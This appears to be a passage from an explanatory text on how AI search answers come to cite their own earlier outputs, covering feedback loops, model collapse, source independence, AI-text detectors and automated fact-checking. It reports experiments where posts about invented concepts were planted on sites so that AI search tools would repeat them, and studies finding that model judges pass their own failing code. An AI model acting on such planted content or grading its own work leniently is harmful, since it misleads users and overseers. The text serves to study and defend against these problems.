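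Further training weakens the trace. After a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text, the average *p*-value for a model trained on 10% watermarked data rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. A watermark that depends on the previous four tokens left a much fainter trace than one that depends on a single token. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the test would work for a few watermarked pages among trillions of pretraining tokens.

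The test needs so many tokens because the trace is faint. With 225,000 tokens, a share of about 25.4% instead of 25% is enough for a *p*-value of 10⁻⁵. In a 40-token answer, the same excess would amount to less than a fifth of one token, so the test could not detect it in a single answer.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) narrows the test to a known collection. A publisher watermarks a set of exam questions for models and can later check whether a model trained on them. The result still applies to the whole set and doesn't show what the model learned from any one question.

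In the bridge example, a positive test would show that the model had trained on watermarked text from its predecessor, which the provider would already know if it had added such text on purpose. The test would not show that this text included the 2026 article, or that the figure of 412 metres came from the article. To find out, the provider would have to search its training data for the article and, if it was there, estimate its influence on the answer.

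## When a model's own earlier outputs are among its sources

The 2026 article about the Tarn Hollow Bridge can influence later answers without entering any training data, because a search tool can return it as soon as the page is in its index. In the running example, the loop works like this:

1. A user asks for the length with search turned off. The model's memory slightly favours 412 metres over 398 and 420, and it happens to draw 412.
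2. The user has the model expand the answer into an article and publishes it.
3. A search engine's crawler finds the page and adds it to the index.
4. Somebody else asks about the bridge, and the search returns the article.
5. The model reads "412 metres" in the article, repeats it and cites the article as source [2].
6. That person publishes the new answer, and the loop starts again.

The first five steps can take less than a week. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the other topics they tried did not catch on. An invented concept has the advantage of no competing pages, and the length of an obscure bridge may have the same advantage.

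Republishing can also remove clues about where a figure came from. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI rewrites of news articles leave out source information. In a matched comparison, rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped names of people, places and organizations more than twice as often as human adaptations did. If the first article about the bridge credited a chatbot for the length, a rewrite might leave out that credit.

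### Three kinds of model-written source

A self-authored source is a document written by the same model that now retrieves it or trains on it. Text from another model, or from a person who consulted a model, carries different risks:

| Who wrote the page | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The chatbot expands its own answer into an article | The page repeats the model's error, and the model may favour it over other pages |
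| Another model | A rival chatbot writes a guide to the county's bridges | Both models may have learned the same error from the same web pages |
| A person who used a model | A travel writer asks the chatbot for the length, then writes the article herself | The page looks human, but the figure came from the model |

Druck and Smith (2026) point out in *RAG Collapse* that AI-text detectors would not help with the travel writer's article, because a person wrote the words. Conversely, if an engineer measures the bridge and has a chatbot write up the result, a detector may flag the page even though its figure is a real measurement.

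### How common model-written sources are

*Synthetic Sources?* tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers could read 19,154 of the 26,266 pages the engines cited, and a detector classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because the researchers divided 765 AI-generated pages by all 10,453 pages ChatGPT cited, including those they couldn't read.

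Druck and Smith got a much higher figure for ChatGPT. They classified 38.9% of the pages it cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. They used a different detector and counted pages with mixed authorship, but their choice of questions probably explains more of the difference. Most asked for the best product, restaurant or business of some kind, and companies have a commercial reason to publish pages that answer such questions. In June, the rate was 45.8% for these comparison questions and 27.5% for more general ones.

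Estimates for the web as a whole also vary. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, from August 2026, reports significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages from a July crawl. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but Pew could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages, and those may not be typical.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share at about 24% in August 2026, using a sample of pages in all languages. They found AI-generated text to be more common in English, so language doesn't explain the gap with Pew's estimate. Unlike Pew, they corrected for their detectors' errors. They also left out pages with very little text.

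AI-generated text is also more common on less well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. On the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated text, compared with 27.5% on the least central ones, such as those of small businesses and local organizations. *Synthetic Sources?* shows a similar pattern in citations. The 25 sites the engines cited most supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. This matters for obscure questions because a search about a minor bridge, for example, will probably turn up mostly small sites.

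None of these studies identified which model wrote a page, so nobody outside the providers knows how often a search tool cites text written by its own model.

### Simulating the loop

Druck and Smith simulated what happens when it does. Both work for Graphite, which advises companies on how to become more visible in AI search, and Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that the company has a stake in the subject. Their simulations worked like this:

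1. Give a model a question and the text of at least five pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it.
2. Generate ten answers.
3. Have the model expand one or more of the answers into online articles without changing their content.
4. Add these articles to the sources and repeat.

They used 1,019 different questions. Some asked for a comparison, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" Others, which they called editorial questions, asked for general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named the same set of items. An editorial question counted as collapsed when a judge model classified every pair of answers it checked as paraphrases.

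The three simulations differed in how the new articles entered the sources. In Replace All, they replaced every source in each round. In Replace One, they replaced one original source per round. In Search, the researchers added one article per round to a growing pool, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant extracts, so the new articles had to compete with the original pages. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before any new article, and in the last, for the model GPT-5.2 Chat:

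| Simulation | Rounds | Comparison, first round | Comparison, last round | Editorial, first round | Editorial, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 10 | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | 20 | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | 30 | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |

Across all models and versions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 126 had already collapsed in the first round, so the new articles can't have caused every case. They probably caused most, because the answers did not collapse in a control without self-authored articles. Answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in most of their simulations.

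One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. The ten answers differed at first, and half of them included the streamer xQc. By the fifth round, every answer named the same people, including xQc but not Ninja, whom many of the early answers had mentioned. When Druck and Smith ran the same simulation nine times, different streamers remained in the answers each time.

A single self-authored page had a large effect. In the second round, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed in Replace One, where only one source was new, compared with 28.7% in Replace All, where every source was new.

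### Whether models prefer their own text

One page had so much influence because the models cited it far more often than the others. In the second round of Replace One, the citation rate was 38.9% for self-authored pages, 9.4% for original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated, and 7.4% for human-written ones. The small gap between the last two suggests that AI authorship alone was not the main reason models cited self-authored pages so often.

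Druck and Smith tested whether self-authored pages were cited more often because they were better sources for these questions. They had GPT-5.2 score every page for relevance, accuracy, thoroughness and five other qualities. Self-authored pages scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question. But among pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the citation rate was still 38.2% for self-authored pages and 13.3% for original ones. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points, and being AI-generated had no measurable effect.

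Druck and Smith interpret this gap as a likely sign of self-bias, meaning that the model prefers its own answers in its own style. The evidence is suggestive, but the model wrote each of these articles from the original pages and its earlier answer to the same question. The article therefore already contained most of what the next answer would include, and a quality score may not fully capture that. A fairer comparison would add an article that another model wrote from the same pages. They have not yet tried this, and they acknowledge that some unmeasured quality could explain the gap.

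Such an explanation has a precedent in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), where a difference in content looked like a preference for an author. The researchers condensed the same retrieved documents with different methods, some of which used language models. Models at first appeared to answer more accurately with text from a language model, or from a model of their own family. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared versions that had kept the same amount of the information needed for the answer. The study measured the accuracy of answers rather than citations, so it doesn't directly contradict *RAG Collapse*.

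A search tool can also favour model-written pages before the model reads anything. In the Search simulation, self-authored articles made up a larger share of the search results than of the pool. Earlier researchers had found that dense retrievers, which match pages to questions by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning, tend to rank model-written passages above human-written ones with similar content.

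Two recent studies trace this tendency to training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports tests of a retriever called E5 on two datasets. Before its final training on examples of relevant pages, E5 strongly favoured model-written text on one dataset and human-written text on the other. Afterwards, it moderately favoured model-written text on both. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that the bias arises because superficial features of the text go along with relevance in the training examples, and the retriever learns to use them as a shortcut. If this is right, developers may be able to reduce the bias by choosing different training examples.

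### Uniform answers and false answers

*RAG Collapse* uses "collapse" to mean that the answers became alike, not that they became false. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because the answers to those should all be the same.

The simulations also leave out much of the real web. Nobody published new human-written pages during them, and in two of the three versions the model received the self-authored articles automatically. Search companies might also filter out AI-generated pages or near-duplicates. The 79.6% therefore shows that the loop can narrow answers when nothing interrupts it, but it is not a forecast for real search tools.

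A similar experiment did measure accuracy. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the search company NAVER, found ten web pages for each of 1,000 search questions. They then added 20 AI-generated articles per question, one at a time. A small model had written these articles by combining original pages and adding keywords to help them rank.

When AI-generated articles made up 67% of the pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. They received 87% of the citations when a keyword formula ranked the pages, and 82% when a language model did. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with the keyword formula and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model.

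Accuracy held up partly because the new articles were correct more often than the original pages (66.8% compared with 51.7%). The small model also never built an article from another AI-generated one, so every new article was one step away from a human-written page. The experiment shows that a search tool can lose most of its human-written sources without any visible drop in accuracy, but it didn't test several rounds of copying.

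In a second scenario, the added articles contained deliberately altered names and numbers. With the keyword formula, these articles made up 19% of the top ten results, but the answering model cited almost none of them, and accuracy fell only to 65.6%. With the language model, almost none of them appeared in the results. Part of this resistance may have come from the correct pages that remained available for comparison, and a question about an obscure bridge might have no such pages.

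Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for a decline in accuracy on the real web. They sampled newly published websites over the 33 months to May 2025, by which time about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted. A model extracted up to five factual claims from each site, and people tried to verify them using established sources. Months with more AI-generated text did not have a higher share of refuted claims. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance.

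With only 33 monthly samples, the study could have missed a small increase in errors. A claim also counted as an error only if the checkers found reliable evidence against it, so an invented bridge length would probably have been labeled "not enough evidence". Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that AI-generated text has made the web much less accurate so far. The researchers did find that AI-generated sites resembled each other more in meaning than other sites did, which fits the concern about uniformity.

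### The same loop through training

If developers train a new model on an older model's text, errors and omissions can accumulate from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse.

Suppose the training data contain ten documents about the bridge. Seven give its length as 412 metres, two as 398 and one as 420. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes ten new documents, picking a length at random for each. The next model trains only on the new documents, and so on. One possible sequence is:

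| Generation | 412 metres | 398 metres | 420 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| First model | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Second model | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Third model | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth model | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A length that disappears can't come back, because it is missing from every later model's sources. Eventually only one length remains. The chance that a given length is the one that remains equals its original share, so it is 70% for 412 metres, 20% for 398 and 10% for 420. If the bridge is 398 metres long, there is an 80% chance that all the documents will end up giving the same wrong figure.

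*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. It describes an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Rare cases disappear first because a sample may not contain them at all. For example, a random sample of a million documents will often miss something that appears less than once in every million.

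They tested this on OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors on real text and sometimes produced sentences that the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance got only slightly worse.

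Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained a series of small models on children's stories. Errors increased when they replaced the previous stories with each new generation's, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals.

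They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. If the data accumulate, the error that generation *i* adds is proportional to 1/*i*², because each new generation's text is a smaller share of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error stays limited over any number of generations. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows steadily with the number of generations.

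*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing. A model can do somewhat worse than it would have with real data without deteriorating further. However, the limit on the error isn't universal. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that some models can collapse severely even when the data accumulate.

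Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of model collapse in the research. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers delete all earlier data, but they still take the loss of rare cases seriously. That loss is the most relevant risk for someone checking a single answer, because a model can lose the correct length of one bridge while its average performance stays the same.

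Keeping the original data also protects only the information those data contain. The county archive's page would preserve the opening date of 1932, but it doesn't give a length. If no other human-written page does, the only figure available to the next model is the one an earlier model produced.

### The second answer about the bridge

The first answer about the bridge's length had no source. The second cites an article that gives the same figure, so it passes a citation check. A reader would probably trust the second answer more, although nobody has measured the bridge since the first. The figure still comes from one random draw, much as small chance differences in early answers determined which streamers survived each Twitch simulation.

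The figure could look even better supported in the next round. Suppose the travel writer copies "412 metres" from the second answer into a guidebook, and a volunteer at the county archive copies it from the guidebook onto the archive's 2009 page. The third answer could then cite three pages, two of them by people. The second answer was wrong to cite the archive page for the length, but the same citation would now pass the check as well.

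## Judging whether sources are independent

A reader who opened the three pages behind that third answer would find 412 metres on all of them, and would probably stop doubting it. The reasoning is familiar:

1. Several sources make the same claim.
2. Each source is more likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.
3. The sources' errors are independent.
4. Therefore, the sources together support the claim more strongly than any one of them does.

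Counting pages tests only the first premise. The second premise rules out some pages, because a website that makes up lengths is no more likely to print "412" for a bridge that is 412 metres long than for one that is 350 metres long.

Independence is hard to judge from the text of the sources alone. Two sources' errors are independent if, when a claim is false, one source making it doesn't raise the chance that the other does too. This condition fails when one source copies the other or when both share a common origin. Two instruments that share a faulty power supply can give the same wrong reading, and two writers who have never met can take the same wrong length from one old map.

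### Circular reporting before language models

Circular reporting occurs when one piece of information arrives by several routes and looks like several confirmations. In the early 2000s, intelligence agencies in different countries relied on forged documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. A US intelligence official later said that the same bad information had arrived by different routes.

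Wikipedia made such loops easy to start. In July 2008, as a private joke, a 17-year-old student edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". According to Wikipedia, the name stayed for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and some university press books. The article later cited one of those newspapers as a source for the name.

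The cartoonist Randall Munroe called this process "citogenesis" in 2011. Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents begins with a Sir Malcolm Augustus Thornhill, whom an editor credited in 2007 with making the first cardboard box. Another editor removed him a year later, but at least two books had included him by 2009.

### What a second source adds

The value of a second source is easiest to work out with odds. Suppose a claim starts at even odds (1 to 1), and a source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the claim from that source multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

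An independent second source of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second source copies the first, it would repeat the claim whether or not the claim was true, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 80%, as it would with twenty copies.

A reader often doesn't know whether the second source copied the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it did, and that an independent source makes the claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Once the first source has made the claim, the second will repeat it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second source's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

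| Second source | Multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 50% chance that it copied | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Certainly copied | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A page that merely repeats the model's earlier answer belongs in the last row. Once the model had given 412 metres, the article would contain that figure whatever the bridge's actual length, so it adds no evidence beyond the earlier answer.

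People have made the same mistake without computers. While researching his novel *Roots*, Alex Haley told Gambian experts his family's story about an ancestor named Kunta Kinte. He then met a man in the village of Juffure who told him a very similar story, which seemed to confirm his family's. Investigators later traced the man's version to what Haley had told the experts.

### If the publisher checked

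The publisher of the 2026 article may have checked the length before posting it, which would make the article real evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how often publishers check and how many errors they catch.

Suppose publishers drop any figure they find to be wrong and print every correct one. If one publisher in ten checks, and a check catches 90% of wrong figures, then 91% of wrong figures still get printed. Seeing a figure in print therefore multiplies the odds that it is correct by 1/0.91, or about 1.1, which raises a probability of 80% to only 81%. If every publisher checked that well, the multiplier would be 10 and the probability would reach 98%. So the objection is right in principle, and a thorough check would be stronger evidence than the independent source in the table.

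Evidence from academic publishing suggests that people often don't check the sources they cite. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it, and that the rest probably copy the reference from someone else's list.

In a more recent case, the researcher Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues invented a disease. ThePrint describes two preprints by a fictitious author, one of which included the sentence "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, by mid-April 2024, Copilot called the disease "intriguing and relatively rare" and Perplexity put its prevalence at one in 90,000. Some scientists also cited the preprints, which Smithsonian Magazine takes as a sign that they had not read them.

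A reader should therefore assume a claim was checked only if the page documents the check, for example by naming the engineer who measured the bridge or the drawing that gives its length.

### How fast one origin becomes many pages

The experiment with an invented concept, described earlier from Southern's news article, shows how easily one author can produce a set of agreeing citations. Liu, Hong and colleagues ran the tests in April and published the full results in October in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They wrote articles on three subjects and posted them on nine public websites. They invented two of the subjects, an engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol and a keyboard. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

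Each article contained markers, such as made-up statistics found nowhere else, so the researchers could recognise their own material in an answer. They then questioned ten AI search tools every day, four from the English-language market and six from the Chinese one.

| Subject | Tools that cited the articles within seven days | Later answers that cited them | Later answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
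| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns cover only the tools that cited the articles, starting from the day each first did. Across all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker.

Southern counted four tools, probably the English-language ones among the eight. His remark that most other topics did not catch on fits the keyboard and the debate, but not a second round with ten more invented subjects. Articles on nine of those ten were cited by at least one tool, and eight tools cited those on the most successful subject. No tool cited the articles on the tenth, a scented storage box. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tools misread its name and searched for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the articles in either round.

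The debate about programmers probably did worst because the web already had plenty of pages about it, although the subjects differed in other ways too.

In a separate test, the researchers paid a marketing company $14 to publicise an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the company had put 13 posts on five websites. An hour later, one search tool cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. Someone checking that answer could have found the same details on five sites and mistaken them for five independent sources. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

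### Counting origins instead of pages

The most useful test is to follow each claim back to its earliest statement. Pages that lead to the same statement count as one source. If the trail ends at a page that gives no source, that page is one source of unknown quality.

Tracing a claim can show that sources that seem independent share one origin. In 2009, someone edited the Wikipedia article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, to add an unsupported release year of 1991, and the BBC repeated the year in 2011. People who asked primary sources kept getting 1989, but the BBC's reputation made the error hard to remove, and the correct year returned only after another news outlet looked into the case in 2019.

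The earliest statement may no longer be online. Liu and colleagues deleted their first set of articles after 11 days, and some tools were still citing those articles when the measurements ended four days later.

Archived copies help with this and with dating pages. A publisher can put any date on a page, but a web archive records when it saved each copy. If a copy from before the model existed contains the claim, the page did not get the claim from the model. The page could still have taken it from another unreliable source, as the newspapers did with the Brazilian aardvark. A missing copy proves little, because archives are incomplete.

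If a page is old enough to have been in a model's training data, the model may have learned a figure from it. In that case, the page and the model's answer from parametric memory count as one source.

Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared facts, because careful independent authors will agree on the truth. There are many ways to be wrong, so two pages with the same odd mistake, such as "Brazilian aardvark", probably got it from the same place. Shared unusual wording is evidence of copying for the same reason, and the markers in the invented articles relied on this. Different wording is much weaker evidence that two pages are independent, because a chatbot can rewrite a page in seconds.

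A reader who suspects that the model wrote a source can also ask the provider to compare the page with its stored outputs. If a matching answer predates the page, the page probably came from the model, but if the answer came later, the model may have been quoting the page. A page with no match could still be AI-generated, since the publisher may have reworded the answer or used another company's model.

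### Why a detector can't settle one page

It would be quicker to run the page through an AI-text detector. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written pages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones (its false-positive rate). What a flag means still depends on how common AI-written pages are among pages like this one. These are the numbers for 10,000 pages:

| Share of pages that are AI-written | AI-written pages flagged | Human-written pages flagged | Chance that a flagged page is AI-written |
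|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 140 of 7,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 31% |

Someone checking a single page has to decide which share of AI-generated pages to assume. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated the share at 29.5% for .com pages and 5.8% for .gov pages. With this detector, a flag would be right 95% of the time on a .com page and 73% of the time on a .gov page. For a page that an archive saved in 2009, the share is practically zero, so any flag would be a false alarm.

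Real detectors' error rates also vary. Visokay and colleagues set two open detectors to flag 1% of human-written text in standard test collections, then ran them on web pages from before 2022. They treated every flag as an error, because hardly anyone was publishing model-written pages at the time.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
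| English, 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| English, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-written English text in one standard collection. Given that rate and the study's estimates of how common AI text is, a flag from Open Pangram would be right about 89% of the time on an English page, but only about 39% of the time on a page that mixes English with another language. It caught just 36% of AI-written text in languages other than English, so the lack of a flag on such text is very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

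Like any second source, a second detector helps only if its errors are independent of the first one's. On human-written English pages, the errors of Open Pangram and Binoculars appeared independent, since both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But their misses on AI-written text overlapped more than expected by chance, so two clean results are weaker evidence of human authorship than they seem.

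Pooling many pages from one website also reduces errors. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) used Binoculars to find sites consisting mostly of AI-written text. In nine out of ten trials, they missed no more than 15.2% of such sites when they judged each by one page, and no more than 1.5% when they used 15 pages. But this method classifies whole sites, so it would not flag a local history site written mostly by volunteers, even if a chatbot wrote one of the pages. It also wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors can mistake text that models have memorised for text that models wrote.

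A commercial detector, Pangram 4, did much better in the tests by Visokay and colleagues. It flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022 as AI-written. Its developer gave the researchers free use of it but had no say in the study. At that error rate, a flag would probably be right over 95% of the time even if only 1% of pages were AI-written. The researchers still say that no detector's output should be treated as conclusive evidence of authorship. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the detector's result did not settle the question.

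Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether this model wrote the text. Even knowing that it did would not show where the figure of 412 metres came from.

### The bridge's two sources

The opening date, 1932, appears only in Source 1, the county archive page. If a web archive has a 2009 copy of the page that includes the date, the archivist did not get it from the model. The page then counts as one independent source, which makes the date 80% likely to be correct on the earlier assumptions. A newspaper report of the opening could raise this to 94%, unless the archivist took the date from that report.

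The bridge's length and the claim that it was the first of its kind in the county are supported only by Source 2, which leads back to the model's earlier answer. If the article didn't mention that its author used a chatbot, a reader could trace both claims only as far as the article. The provider might be able to trace them to the earlier answer by finding it in its stored outputs.

The page that gives 398 metres at least did not copy its figure from the article, but another chatbot may have supplied the number.

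The same tests would expose the third answer, with its article, guidebook and updated archive page. The guidebook might be hard to trace if the travel writer didn't name her source. The archive page would be easier. It is dated 2009 and now gives a length of 412 metres, but a copy saved in 2009 would show no length, so a reader who compared the two would know that someone added the figure later.

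## Checking a claim against outside evidence

A source can be independent of the model and still be wrong. In each of these two invented cases, the claim is either true or supported by its citation, but not both. The second is a variant of the bridge answer that cites the wrong page for the date.

| Sentence | What the cited page contains | What happened | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
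| It is 412 metres long [2] | A length of 412 metres | A surveyor measures 398 metres | Yes | No |
| It opened in 1932 [2] | No date | Newspapers from 1932 report the opening | No | Yes |

To find out which sentence is true, someone has to look beyond the cited pages.

### Automatic fact-checkers

FActScore, a 2023 method, split model-written biographies into short facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. It would have counted the name "Brazilian aardvark" as supported while Wikipedia included it. SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google. A language model writes search queries for each fact and judges the fact from the short extracts in the results. If the fact is the length of the bridge, the extracts might all come from the 2026 article.

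Short extracts are also a poor match for research agents' reports, where the evidence for one sentence may be spread across several papers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker for such reports, DeepFact-Eval:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several different search queries.
3. It retrieves documents and summarises them.
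4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

The verdict is "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". A sentence counts as supported only if every part of it is.

### When the experts were wrong

Researchers need correct answers to test a checker, and those answers usually come from experts. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check reports on questions from their own fields. The reports included 143 claims whose answers the researchers already knew, 120 of them with planted errors such as a reversed cause and effect. Working alone, the experts correctly judged only 60.8% of the 143.

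That figure mostly measures missed errors, so it doesn't mean that experts get 39% of ordinary claims wrong. It implies that they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how they did on the 23 sound claims.

The researchers therefore used programs to challenge the labels. When a program gave a different answer from the label, it had to provide evidence, and an expert decided whether its case was stronger than the case for the existing label. Over three rounds with increasingly strong programs, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

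In the first round, when the expert had been wrong and the program was right, the expert changed to the correct verdict 80% of the time. When the expert had been right and the program was wrong, the expert abandoned the correct verdict about one time in six. Both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and none of those labels improved.

Huang and colleagues then scored several checkers against the revised labels, counting "inconclusive" and "contradictory" together as unsupported. All but the last row used the model GPT-4.1:

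| Checker | Accuracy | "Supported" verdicts that were right | Supported claims it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that answered "supported" every time would have beaten SAFE. GPT-Researcher, a research agent adapted for checking, answered "supported" almost every time.

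The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval a little, because versions of it made the challenges in two of the three rounds. But it agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench, two older test sets it had no part in making. When the researchers re-examined the disagreements, they attributed more than 60% of them to faulty labels or ambiguous claims. They did not re-examine the cases where the checker and the label agreed, though both could be wrong there too.

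DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. DeepFact-Eval also depends on published evidence, so spending more won't help if nobody has published a measurement of the bridge.

### One model checking another

DeepFact-Eval is a language model that checks the output of other language models. Such a checker may judge its own output too leniently, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

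Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the first problem on coding tasks, where running the code shows whether it passes a test. They counted how often each model passed failing code. GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often for its own code as for code by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for Gemma 3 27B. On a second set of tasks, which tested whether models followed instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant preference.

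Some apparent favouritism may come from the difficulty of the questions. A model's wrong answers tend to be on questions it finds hard, and it will be a poor judge of anyone's answers to those questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments but also had each judge assess another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Most of the models they tested were older than those in the coding study. If difficulty is the main cause, switching to another model of similar ability will not help much.

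Shared mistakes are harder to notice because they look like agreement. Suppose two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Replacing one checker with a less similar model, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. In this example, it helps more to replace that checker with a model that accepts half as many false claims, which reduces the figure to 6.3% at the original correlation.

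The two correlations in the example come from the study, which tested 15 open-weight models by reading their verdicts from their internal activations. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

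Adding more models has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, a task much like judging whether a source supports a claim. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the items.

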